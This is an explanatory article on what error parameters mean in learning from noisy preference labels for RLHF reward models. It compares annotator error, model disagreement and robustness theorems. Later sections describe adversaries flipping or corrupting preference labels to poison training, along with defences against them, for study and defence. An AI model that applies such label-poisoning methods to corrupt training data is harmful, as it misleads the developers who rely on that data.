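# What the error parameter means in learning from noisy preference labels: disagreement with the true utility or with the annotator

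## The true order, the annotator's label and the model's prediction

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fitting a language model to what people want from it. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer they choose from each pair, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Both people and reward models make mistakes when comparing answers, so theorems and experiments on RLHF often include a small error rate, usually written ε. It may measure how often people's choices disagree with the truth, how often the reward model disagrees with people's choices, or how often the reward model disagrees with the truth. Truth here means a score that each answer has regardless of how anyone judged it.

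### From pairs to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response was chosen by the annotator, who is a person or sometimes a language model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response recommends a polite acknowledgement and drafts a short apology with a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. Developers collect comparisons because people can say which of two responses is better more easily, and often more reliably, than they can give either one an absolute score (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*).

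The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. To connect such numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the formula gives the probability that a judge picks the first:

P(first over second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

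The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 0.85 gives 1 / (1 + 0.427), or about 0.70. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores does not change the probability.

Training turns this formula into a loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the loss for each recorded pair as −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). The loss is 0.36 if the model scores the chosen response 0.85 higher than the rejected one, and 1.21 if it scores it 0.85 lower. The loss depends only on the annotator's choice and the model's two scores, so if the annotator chose the worse response, training pushes the scores the wrong way.

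Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. A wrong order does more harm here than in training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised solution in which optimisation multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β × score), where β sets the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a bad response 0.4 higher than a good one. The odds then shift towards the bad response by a factor of 1.5 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 10.

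### One pair, three orders

Take the two replies to the professor again, and suppose that some function r gives every response its true utility. This assumed function is the utility oracle. Say it puts the polite reply 0.85 above the blunt one. Three different things can now order the pair:

- O, the oracle's order: which response really is better. Here it is the polite reply.
- H, the annotator label: which response the annotator recorded as better.
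- M, the model order: which response the trained reward model scores higher.

Suppose the annotator is hurrying and clicks on the blunt reply. The reward model, trained on thousands of other pairs, scores the polite reply at 1.3 and the blunt one at 0.9, so M differs from H and matches O. Anyone who tests the model against the recorded labels will count this pair as a model error.

Haste is only one reason H may differ from O. Bista notes that annotators work under instructions, time pressure and their own cultural assumptions, and that they may choose a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one even when it is wrong. Such habits can also produce correct labels. An annotator who always picks the longer text would have chosen the polite reply, so H would have matched O even though the choice was based only on length. The three orders show only which reply ranks higher,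 not the reason for the ranking.

### Three rates of disagreement

Over many pairs, each comparison between two of these orders has a rate:

- η, the annotator error rate, is the probability that H differs from O.
- m, the model-annotator disagreement, is the probability that M differs from H.
- e, the model-oracle disagreement, is the probability that M differs from O.

For a developer who wants to optimise a language model, e is the rate that matters, because optimisation favours the responses M ranks higher and the developer wants those O ranks higher. A low m does not make up for a high e. The table below shows ten invented pairs of responses, A and B, and two reward models, one that reproduces every label and one that reproduces the true order.

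| Pair | O (true order) | H (label) | M, label-matching model | M, utility-matching model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | B | B | B |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | B | B |
| 7 | A | B | B | A |
| 8 | A | B | B | A |
| 9 | B | B | B | B |
| 10 | B | B | B | B |

The annotator got pairs 2, 7 and 8 wrong, so η is 0.3. The label-matching model has m = 0 and 100% accuracy against the labels, but it repeats all three mistakes, so its e is 0.3. The utility-matching model has m = 0.3 and 70% accuracy against the labels because it gets those three pairs right. A leaderboard built from these labels would therefore wrongly rank the label-matching model first.

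A reward model can reach m = 0 on its training pairs by memorising them. It can reach m = 0 on unseen pairs only if the annotators' mistakes follow some pattern in the responses, because random mistakes can't be predicted from a pair. Disagreement with annotators isn't a good sign in itself, since a model with m = 0.3 may be wrong on three pairs that the annotators labelled correctly. The formulas that link the three rates need further assumptions about where the mistakes fall.

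### Which of the rates can be measured

Of the three, m is easy to measure. The developer sets aside some labelled pairs before training, scores both responses in each pair with the trained reward model, and counts how often the model scores the rejected response higher. This rate is one minus the held-out pairwise accuracy, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists with calibration and downstream behaviour as the proper test of a reward model.

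Neither η nor e can be computed this way, because both depend on O. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) build their theory on a true utility in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, but they state that nobody observes it. Consistent with this, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the reward model as an approximation to human preferences, not to the ground-truth reward.

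The literature is not always so careful with these terms. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as agreement with the ground-truth reward, which is 1 − e, and adds that researchers often estimate it on benchmarks of ranked pairs. If people ranked the pairs, the benchmark measures 1 − m instead. The paper also warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead because, during optimisation, the reward model scores the language model's current outputs, which may be quite unlike those in the benchmark. All three rates depend on which pairs are used to measure them.

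Researchers can use a stand-in for the oracle. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true utility and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. For their noisy condition, they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the order of the large model's scores, which gives a direct measurement of η as 0.336. The same set-up could be used to measure e. But these measurements apply to simulated annotators and an oracle that is itself a trained reward model, so they do not show how often human annotators are wrong.

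### Two interpretations of the Bradley-Terry model

An η of about a third follows from the standard formula, with no further corruption of the labels, because the formula gives the better response a win only with some probability. At a utility difference of 0.85, three labels in ten go to the worse response. How to interpret those three labels depends on where the randomness comes from. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several ways to derive the formula, two of which bear on what an error rate means.

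Sun and colleagues put the randomness in the choice of annotator. The two responses have fixed utilities r₁ and r₂. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and always picks the response with the larger sum. An annotator with biases b₁ and b₂ therefore picks the first response when r₁ + b₁ > r₂ + b₂, or equivalently when b₂ − b₁ < r₁ − r₂. If b₂ − b₁ follows the standard logistic distribution across annotators, the probability of this is σ(r₁ − r₂). When the utilities differ by 0.85, about 70% of annotators pick the better response, and the other 30% pick the worse one because their biases outweigh the difference in utility.

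The alternative, which Sun and colleagues also mention, is to keep the score fixed and treat the choice as random, so the same annotator might answer differently tomorrow. Zeng and colleagues describe one mechanism that would produce this randomness. A person wants a high expected reward but incurs a penalty for departing from a default habit, perhaps because processing information takes effort. For one standard measure of that penalty, the person does best by choosing at random in specific proportions. With two responses, a default of fifty-fifty and a penalty weight of one, these are the Bradley-Terry proportions.

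Labels on single pairs cannot separate the two accounts, since both predict 70%. Asking the same annotator again could, because a biased annotator repeats the same answer, while one who chooses at random may give a different answer each time. If the annotator is biased, only a different annotator can provide new information. The accounts also differ on what counts as a mistake. By definition, η includes every label that differs from O, whatever the reason. A researcher who regards the choice as inherently random may instead treat the sampled choice as the correct label and use ε only for labels reversed afterwards, so ε is usually smaller than η.

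The figure of 0.70 also depends on how utility is scaled relative to the annotator's noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varies the noise of simulated annotators by dividing every utility difference by a temperature. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving all the differences, so annotators who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time. For our pair with a difference of 0.85, the probability of a correct label would drop from 0.70 to 0.60.

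Sun and colleagues also use a looser assumption. They write Δr for the utility gap, the absolute difference in true utility between the two responses, and ξ(Δr) for the probability that the annotator orders a pair with that gap correctly. They require only that ξ rises with the gap and stays between 0.5 and 1. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case ξ = σ. The annotator error rate η is then the average of 1 − ξ(Δr) over the pairs that annotators saw, so it depends on the pairs as well as the annotators. For example, suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the difference in utility between two responses is normally distributed around zero. If the variance of that difference is 1, they label about 67.5% of pairs correctly (η = 0.325); if it is 10, they label about 84.3% correctly (η = 0.157). Sun and colleagues give these percentages but attach them to the variance of a single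 response's utility. With a variance of 1 for each response, the correct share is about 72.5%.

### The assumption of a single true utility

O exists only if the oracle does, and the oracle's existence is an assumption. Sun and colleagues' first assumption is that every response to a prompt has a fixed number as its utility. Zeng and colleagues explain that a utility function can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences cover every pair and contain no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

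Using one utility function for all annotators requires a further assumption. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard practice treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting labels as noisy observations of one common truth. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead gives each annotator their own latent utility, with random noise added. In that set-up, an annotator who prefers the blunt reply to the professor and labels it as better makes no error, whereas the same label adds to η under a single oracle that ranks the polite reply higher.

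Training cannot show which description is right, because it produces a ranking either way. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that, with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to assign scores, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This holds whether or not a common utility lay behind the labels. The rate m doesn't require a common utility either, since it compares a recorded label with a computed score. But η and e are undefined until a utility function is specified.

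## How to tell what a stated error parameter measures

Two papers can both assume an error rate of ε = 0.1 and both be correct, even though annotators contradict the true order on 10% of pairs in one and 34% in the other. Five questions usually show which case applies.

1. Which two parties does the rate compare? They may be the annotator and the true order (η), the model and the annotator (m), or the model and the true order (e). The ε in Sun and colleagues' order-consistency proposition, for example, concerns the model and the annotator. All the papers below compare a recorded label with some cleaner version of it.
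2. Is the reference a fixed order or a sampled choice? The cleaner version may be the true order O, or it may be a choice drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which can itself contradict O.
3. Is the rate an average, or conditional on the pair? An average of 10% may hide pairs that annotators nearly always get wrong.
4. Do the errors fall at random, depend on the difficulty of the pair, or come from an adversary? Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but an adversary can make all of them point the same way.
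5. Does the final guarantee count mistakes on clean labels or on noisy ones? A model with no mistakes on clean labels still disagrees with many noisy ones.

Most of the information about what an error parameter measures is in the definition of the noisy dataset. The quantity that the theorem bounds shows how mistakes are counted in the guarantee.

### Flipping the true order and flipping a sampled choice

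Write p for the Bradley-Terry probability that the annotator picks the better response, which is 0.70 for the two replies to the professor.

If a paper starts from the true order and reverses 10% of the labels, the label for this pair is wrong with probability 0.10. If the paper starts from a sampled choice, a wrong label can arise in two ways. The annotator may pick the worse reply and the label may survive unflipped, which has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Or the annotator may pick the better reply and a flip may then reverse it, which has probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The total is 0.34. In general:

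P(label contradicts the true order) = (1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp = ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − p).

With ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.5 for a pair of equally good responses, 0.18 at p = 0.9 and 0.108 at p = 0.99. The two readings of ε therefore agree only if the utility gaps are so large that annotators almost never choose the worse response by chance. For a whole dataset with one flip rate, the same formula holds with 1 − p averaged over the pairs. Aouad and colleagues' simulated annotators contradicted the oracle on 33.6% of pairs without any flips. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels would raise that to 36.9%.

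A reader can't calculate ε from η without also knowing the utility gaps. For example, a pair whose labels are wrong 34% of the time may have p = 0.7 and a flip rate of 0.1, or p = 0.66 and no flips.

Papers that use a sampled reference usually describe two stages. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) first has the annotator choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and treats that choice as the person's true intention. Distraction or tampering may then reverse the recorded label, and ε measures only these reversals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the flip rate in its robust version has the same reference.

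A flip rate below one half never makes the worse response more likely to be labeled as preferred. In the example, 66% of the labels still favor the better response. Someone who knows that ε is 0.1 can recover the original rate by computing (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.70.

### A 10% chance of a random answer

Readers can easily misjudge such a number. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the papers that established RLHF, asked people to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. It fitted a reward model to their answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, but assumed "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random".

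Half of the time, a random answer matches the choice the person would have made anyway, so 10% random answers amount to a flip rate of 5%. Random answering turns p into 0.9p + 0.05, and a flip rate of ε turns it into (1 − 2ε)p + ε, which is the same when ε = 0.05. The flip rate is measured against a sampled choice, which can itself contradict the true order, so the share of labels that contradict the true order is higher. At p = 0.7, that share is 32%, more than six times the flip rate.

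Christiano and colleagues added the term because people make some mistakes however obvious the comparison is. Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer at a utility gap of 10 is about 1 in 22,000, which allows for very few accidental misclicks. With the extra term, it stays near 5%. The term also limits how much one bad label can distort the fit, because the loss on a single pair cannot exceed −log 0.05, or about 3. Without the term, the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for the label approaches zero.

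Nobody had measured the 10%, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues do not explain how they chose it. In the 2022 paper's version, researchers fit the probability of a random answer to the preference data and split it equally between the two options. Christiano and colleagues also ran experiments with a synthetic oracle that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so η was exactly zero apart from ties. An error parameter in a training method is an assumption about the annotator, and the actual annotator may make more or fewer errors.

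### One rate for all pairs or one for each

Christiano and colleagues assume the same 5% flip probability for every pair of clips. Xu and colleagues consider that unrealistic for language data and give each pair its own flip probability. They estimate it by logistic regression from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable each response is under the language model, and the difference between the model's implicit rewards for them. The contradiction formula still holds if it uses the pair's own ε.

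Someone who wants to correct the labels needs to know whether a rate is an average. Two datasets can both have an η of 0.3. In the first, each annotator has an independent 30% chance of getting any pair wrong. A majority vote of three annotators is then wrong on 21.6% of pairs, and a vote of eleven on about 8%. In the second, all annotators get the same 30% of pairs wrong and the rest right, so a majority vote of any size is also wrong on 30% of pairs.

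Conditional error rates are dangerous when they exceed one half, because the recorded label for those pairs is wrong more often than not. When Xu and colleagues' estimate for a pair is above 0.5, their method trains the model against the recorded label. This helps only if the estimate is right, so their guarantee assumes an accurate model of the flips.

### Im and Li's mislabeled and uncertain data

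*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines two kinds of noisy dataset, and a reader can quickly tell them apart using the five questions.

An ε-mislabeled dataset is made by taking noise-free preferences and reversing each label independently with probability ε. Because ε measures disagreement with a fixed order and is the same for every pair, it equals η here. At ε = 0.1, 10% of labels are wrong on average, regardless of the utility gaps.

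In an ω-uncertain dataset, the annotator records the better response with probability σ(Δr / ω), where Δr is the utility gap. The parameter ω is a temperature, not an error rate. For the two replies to the professor, lowering ω from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share of wrong labels from 30% to 15%. Errors are still random, but they are more common when the utility gap is small. With ω = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so Xu and colleagues would call the dataset clean, although Im and Li call it uncertain.

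The amount of noise a given ω produces depends on the data. Im and Li searched for the ω that would reverse 30% of labels on average. They needed 6.5 for one dataset and 34.25 for another, in which the two sides were easier to tell apart. Values of ω from different datasets are therefore comparable only after they are converted into error rates.

### The theorem for mislabeled data

Im and Li's theorem concerns a simplified language model that chooses between two one-token responses, y₊ and y₋. The model represents each prompt by an embedding, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The N training prompts are split evenly between two clusters, one around a direction μ₊, where y₊ is the preferred response, and one around μ₋, where y₋ is preferred. Both clusters follow the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. A parameter γ measures how tightly they are packed,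 and the angle between μ₊ and μ₋ is 2φ.

Training adjusts only the last layer of the model, in the continuous-time limit of gradient descent. The loss may be that of DPO or of several related methods. It must initially fall as the margin in favour of the recorded winner rises, and its second derivative must be at most D in absolute value for non-negative margins. The hinge loss is also allowed, with its own value of D. The theorem below uses the quantity s = γ / (5(γ + 2)) − cos φ − 2√δ, where δ is a small positive number that limits the training time.

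Suppose that N ≥ 25, d ≥ 64, 0 ≤ tan φ ≤ √(log N) and s > 0. Let training run for a time t with 0 < t ≤ τ sin(δ) / (4β²D), where τ is the inverse learning rate and β scales the margin. If

0 ≤ ε ≤ 1/2 − (16/s² + 3/2) × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N),

then with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²) the population risk satisfies

R(P) ≤ c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c > 0. In addition, for any N, γ and φ, the expected risk at ε = 1/2 is exactly 1/2, and its second derivative with respect to ε is zero there.

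If the two kinds of prompt form tight, well-separated clusters, there is enough data, and training stops early, the model will choose the truly preferred response for nearly every new prompt, even if a large share of its training labels are wrong. The tolerable share approaches one half as N grows. At one half, the labels carry no information and the model does no better than chance. Near that point, the risk rises roughly linearly with the share of wrong labels.

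The proof works because early training does little more than average the effects of the training pairs. Each pair pushes the decision boundary in a direction set by its embedding and label, and flipping the label reverses the push. Random flips at rate ε therefore multiply the average push by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. With enough pairs, the sampling error is small compared with this reduced push. The limit on training time keeps the boundary within an angle δ of its initial direction and ends training before the model can start to fit individual wrong labels.

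The population risk is the probability that the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly, judged by clean preferences. This is clear from the notation, because Im and Li mark noisy labels with a tilde and define the risk without one. In the proof, a new prompt also counts as correct if it falls on its own cluster's side of the boundary, regardless of any recorded label. Finally, the bound could not hold for noisy labels. At ε = 0.3, any model would disagree with at least 30% of them in expectation, because the flips are independent of the prompts. In the previous section's terms, the theorem puts e near zero at η = 0.3, while the same model tested on similarly noisy labels would have an m of about 0.3.

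The theorem's other conditions require far more pairs than its stated minimum of 25. Since γ / (5(γ + 2)) is always below 1/5, s > 0 requires cos φ to be below 1/5, so the two cluster directions must be more than 156 degrees apart and tan φ must be larger than √24. But tan φ may not exceed √(log N), so log N must be greater than 24 and N greater than 26 billion. The 300,000 labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiment would be too few by a factor of almost 90,000. For γ = 2, the tightest clusters in Im and Li's own simulations, the theorem requires about 10⁴³ pairs.

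A more careful proof might not need the upper limit on tan φ. The limit simplifies one error term, but it also excludes clusters that point in exactly opposite directions, which ought to be the easiest case. The separation requirement would remain, and real embeddings seem far from meeting it. Im and Li report an average embedding length of 139.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and a distance of 18.3 between the two cluster means in their better-separated dataset. If both figures are on the same scale, the means are less than 10 degrees apart.

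Their experiments are therefore better read as separate evidence for the same trend than as a test of the theorem. In simulations with 512 dimensions and at most a few thousand examples, accuracy held up at higher noise rates when the clusters were tighter or the sample was larger. The pattern was similar when they fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets. They chose these over HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons, because earlier work estimates that HH-RLHF already contains roughly 25–30% noise. That choice keeps the meaning of ε simple, because if 25% of labels are already wrong, reversing a random 10% of all labels brings the total to 30%, by the same formula as for sampled choices.

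For ω-uncertain data, Im and Li prove a version of the theorem that replaces ε with an upper bound on the resulting error rate and lowers the tolerable noise by a further term of order 1/d. They also remark that the theorem would hold if each pair had its own flip probability, with ε as the average. This seems right only if a pair's flip probability is unrelated to the direction of its embedding. The proof uses the symmetry of each cluster, and flips concentrated on one side of a cluster would change the direction of the average push as well as shrink it.

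### When an adversary chooses which labels to change

Random label flips can be averaged away because nobody chose them to produce a particular result. If an attacker picks the labels with a result in mind, the same fraction of errors does damage that averaging doesn't remove.

Suppose a very large number of annotators label the earlier pair with p = 0.70. Random flips at a known rate of 10% lower the better reply's share from 70% to 66%, which the learner can correct. An attacker who may change 10% of the labels will change only correct ones, which lowers the share to 60% and leaves 40% of the labels wrong, compared with 34% under random flips. The data are then the same as if nobody had interfered and the true p were 0.60. No algorithm can distinguish these two situations, and collecting more labels under the same conditions still gives 60%. The apparent utility gap stays at about 0.41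 instead of 0.85. For a pair with p = 0.55, the attacker could reverse the apparent order.

Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, put both sorts of error into one bound. Their clean label is a sampled Bradley-Terry choice. With probability α, the observed label instead comes from an arbitrary other distribution, which statisticians call Huber corruption. (Christiano and colleagues' random answers are the harmless special case in which α is 0.1 and the other distribution is a fair coin.) A privacy mechanism then flips the label at random with a known probability f. The policy that their method learns falls short of the best policy's true reward by at most a constant times

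κ × ( (1 / (1 − 2f)) × √(log(|Π|/δ) / n) + α ),

where n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, 1 − δ is the confidence level and κ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's behaviour.

Random flips at rate f affect only the part that shrinks with n, which they multiply by 1 / (1 − 2f). A flip rate of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.25, so about 1.6 times as much data makes up for it. A flip rate of 0.4 multiplies it by 5 and requires 25 times as much. The adversarial part, α, does not shrink with n. For example, if f = 0.1 and α = 0.05, and we leave out the constants and the logarithm, the random part falls from 0.0125 with 10,000 pairs to 0.00125 with a million, while the adversarial part stays at 0.05. Weng and colleagues derive matching lower bounds for the underlying estimation problem, so the fixed part does not come from a weak proof. The fixed part is larger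 if the corruption happens after the random flips, because the learner's correction for the flips multiplies it by the same 1 / (1 − 2f).

The ε in their paper is easy to misread. It is a privacy parameter, and the flip rate is f = 1 / (1 + exp(ε)), so a larger ε means fewer errors. A flip rate of 10% corresponds to ε ≈ 2.2, while ε = 0.1 means the mechanism flips 47.5% of labels.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker more freedom. After annotators have compared N pairs of trajectories (recorded sequences of situations and actions), the attacker inspects the whole dataset and rewrites up to εN entries, changing the preference, the trajectories or both. Both papers use the name Huber contamination, but Weng and colleagues' model corrupts labels independently and leaves the responses unchanged.

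In this model, ε measures how much the corrupted dataset differs from the original one, whose labels are sampled Bradley-Terry choices. Original labels that contradict the true order by chance do not count towards ε. Using a measured η of 0.34 as ε would treat ordinary disagreement as an attack and give a far too pessimistic bound.

To limit the attacker's influence, the learner fits the reward model to the fraction 1 − ε of entries that it can explain best and discards the rest. The guarantee concerns the value of the resulting policy under the true reward, so it is a clean guarantee. For most of the results, the shortfall from the best policy has the form

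g(ε) + c / √N.

One of the bounds shows both parts in the sum √(εH) × d^(1/4) + √((d/N) × log(HdN/δ)), where H is the number of steps in a trajectory and d is now the number of features that describe a step. Only the second part contains N. Mandal and colleagues mostly omit that part from their main results because they assume N is large enough for the corruption to dominate.

The size of g depends on how varied the data are. If the pairs cover every direction in feature space, g is almost proportional to ε. Under two weaker assumptions about coverage, it grows like √ε or like the fourth root of ε. With 1% of the entries corrupted, the three rates give 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32 before constants. To halve the bound, corruption would have to be cut to about a half, a quarter or a sixteenth of its level, respectively.

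*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal et al., 2026) extends the analysis to n agents with separate preferences. Each entry in the dataset holds one preference label per agent, and an attacker may rewrite a fraction ε of the entries. An entry counts once, however many of its n labels the attacker changes. The paper bounds the Nash gap, which is the total that the agents could gain, under their true rewards, if each of them alone switched to a better strategy. With broad coverage, the bound is roughly nε + n/√m, where m is the number of entries. If the data cover only one equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it, ε becomes √ε. More data again reduces only the term with m. Earlier lower bounds show that some loss proportional to ε is unavoidable under broad coverage in related settings with one or two agents, but whether weaker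 coverage forces a loss of √ε is an open question.

Im and Li also expect a somewhat weaker version of their theorem to hold if an attacker contaminates at most N^c of N samples, with c between 0 and 1. For c = 0.5, that is 1% of 10,000 samples but 0.1% of a million. Because this fraction vanishes as the dataset grows, their expectation is consistent with a permanent loss when the contaminated fraction stays constant.

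A guarantee can also be clear-cut without involving the true order. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) allow an attacker to flip at most K of N labels. For a simple class of policies, they calculate in advance how much flipping each pair would disturb DPO training, and their method removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect. They then bound how far training on the attacked data can drift from standard DPO on the original data, for any choice of K flips. The disturbance to each training step is of order K/N, so it shrinks if K stays fixed as the dataset grows, but not if the attacker controls a fixed share of the labels.

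"Clean" in this paper means free of the attack, and the bound does not depend on how the labels relate to the true order. Even if the drift were zero, the result would only be the model that the original labels produce. If the annotators consistently preferred confident but incorrect answers, the defended model would learn that preference too.

### The parameters side by side

| Paper and parameter | Parties compared | Reference | Type of error | What is guaranteed |
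|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: 10% random answers, equal to 5% flips | Recorded answer and Bradley-Terry choice | Sampled choice | Random, same rate for all pairs | Nothing; the term is part of the fitted model |
| *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*: probability of a random answer | Recorded answer and the preference model's choice | Sampled choice | Random, one rate fitted to the data | Nothing for this term |
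| Xu and colleagues: ε for each pair | Recorded label and Bradley-Terry choice | Sampled choice | Depends on features of the pair | Consistency comparable to training on clean labels, if the flip probabilities are accurate |
| Im and Li: ε | Recorded label and noise-free preference | Fixed order | Random, same rate for all pairs | Low risk on clean preferences |
| Im and Li: ω, a temperature | Recorded label and noise-free preference | Fixed order | Random, more frequent on close pairs | Low risk on clean preferences, after conversion of ω to an error rate |
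| Weng and colleagues: flip rate f = 1/(1 + exp(ε)), and α | Recorded label and Bradley-Terry choice | Sampled choice | Random flips (f) and arbitrary corruption (α) | Policy's true reward; the part with f shrinks with more data, α stays |
| Mandal and colleagues: ε | Corrupted and original entries | Sampled choice | Adversary who has seen the data | Policy's value under the true reward; g(ε) stays |
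| Nika and colleagues: ε | Corrupted and original entries | Sampled choice for each agent | Adversary who has seen the data | Nash gap under the true rewards; a term in ε or √ε stays |
| Yang and colleagues: K flips among N labels | Attacked and original labels | Original label, right or wrong | Adversary | Closeness to DPO trained on the original labels; a term of order K/N stays if the share is constant |

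## Converting agreement with annotators into agreement with the true order

Converting m, which a developer can measure, into e, which matters for optimisation, requires the annotator error rate η and some knowledge of whether the model and the annotators make errors on the same pairs.

### Two disagreements cancel

Ties aside, a pair has only two possible orders. If the model disagrees with the annotator and the annotator disagrees with the true order, the model must agree with the true order. So the model is wrong exactly when one of these disagreements occurs without the other. The sum m + η counts every pair with both disagreements twice, although the model is right on all of them, and both counts have to come off:

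e = m + η − 2 P(M≠H and H≠O).

This holds for any model and any annotators. In the earlier table of ten pairs, η was 0.3. The label-matching model never disagreed with a label, so the last term is zero and e = 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. The utility-matching model disagreed on exactly the three mislabelled pairs, so e = 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.

Nobody can observe the last term without knowing O. But the probability in it can't be negative, and it can't exceed the smaller of m and η. It follows that

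|m − η| ≤ e ≤ m + η.

(If m + η is above 1, the upper limit is 2 − m − η.)

The model reaches the upper limit if it copies every annotator mistake, so that all its disagreements with the annotators are mistakes of its own. At the lower limit, if m is larger than η, the model corrects every annotator mistake, and the remaining m − η disagreements are its own mistakes. If m is smaller, every disagreement corrects an annotator mistake, but the model still repeats the other η − m.

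Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error when its errors may depend on the labeller's. The inequality also bounds the error rate measured on noisy labels, given the classifier's true error rate and the labels' error rate. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, give an example with labels that are wrong 6% of the time. A spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could have a measured rate from 5.5% to 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 1% could measure from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter could have the lower measured rate.

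Another form of the identity uses the pairs that both the model and the annotator get wrong:

m = e + η − 2 P(M≠O and H≠O).

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) uses a version of this to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its agreement with other models. It shows that raw agreement equals accuracy, so m equals e, if the model is wrong on exactly half of the pairs that the annotators got wrong. The paper's example has four data points and two classifiers, each wrong on two points, with one mistake in common. Each classifier is 50% accurate, and they agree 50% of the time, so agreement gives the right accuracy even though neither classifier does better than chance. Agreement with the annotators understates a model's accuracy if the model repeats fewer than half of their mistakes, and overstates it if the model repeats more than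 half.

### Fresh noise at a constant rate

The usual way to fill in the missing term is to assume fresh noise at a constant rate. Each label is wrong with probability η, whatever the pair and whatever the model predicts for it. The model and the annotator then disagree in two situations. The model may be wrong while the annotator is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or the model may be right while the annotator is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. Adding these gives

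m = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η,

and solving for e gives

e = (m − η) / (1 − 2η).

The first formula has the same form as the earlier one for a random flip applied to a sampled Bradley-Terry choice, because both combine two independent reversals. Readers with only a flip rate relative to sampled choices need to convert it to η first.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, derived the expression for m in an early theorem on learning from mislabelled data. They use ε for the largest acceptable value of e, the learned rule's disagreement with the true rule, and η for the noise rate. A rule with a true error above ε disagrees with the noisy examples at a rate of at least η + ε(1 − 2η), while the correct rule disagrees at a rate of η. Their learner can tell the two apart once it has enough examples to detect a difference of ε(1 − 2η).

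Suppose η = 0.25 and m = 0.30. The formula gives e = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10, so a model that agrees with 70% of the labels agrees with the true order on 90% of pairs. The bounds alone allow any e from 0.05 to 0.55. The table shows how 1,000 test pairs would divide in each case. In every row, the annotators are wrong on 250 pairs and the model disagrees with 300 labels.

| Case | Only the annotator is wrong | Both are wrong | Only the model is wrong | e |
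|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 250 | 0 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Fresh noise | 225 | 25 | 75 | 0.10 |
| Upper limit | 0 | 250 | 300 | 0.55 |

The measured figures are identical in all three rows, so the difference between 0.05, 0.10 and 0.55 comes entirely from an assumption. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, reviews methods for modelling noisy labels and finds that most make this assumption, treating labellers as independent of one another given the correct label.

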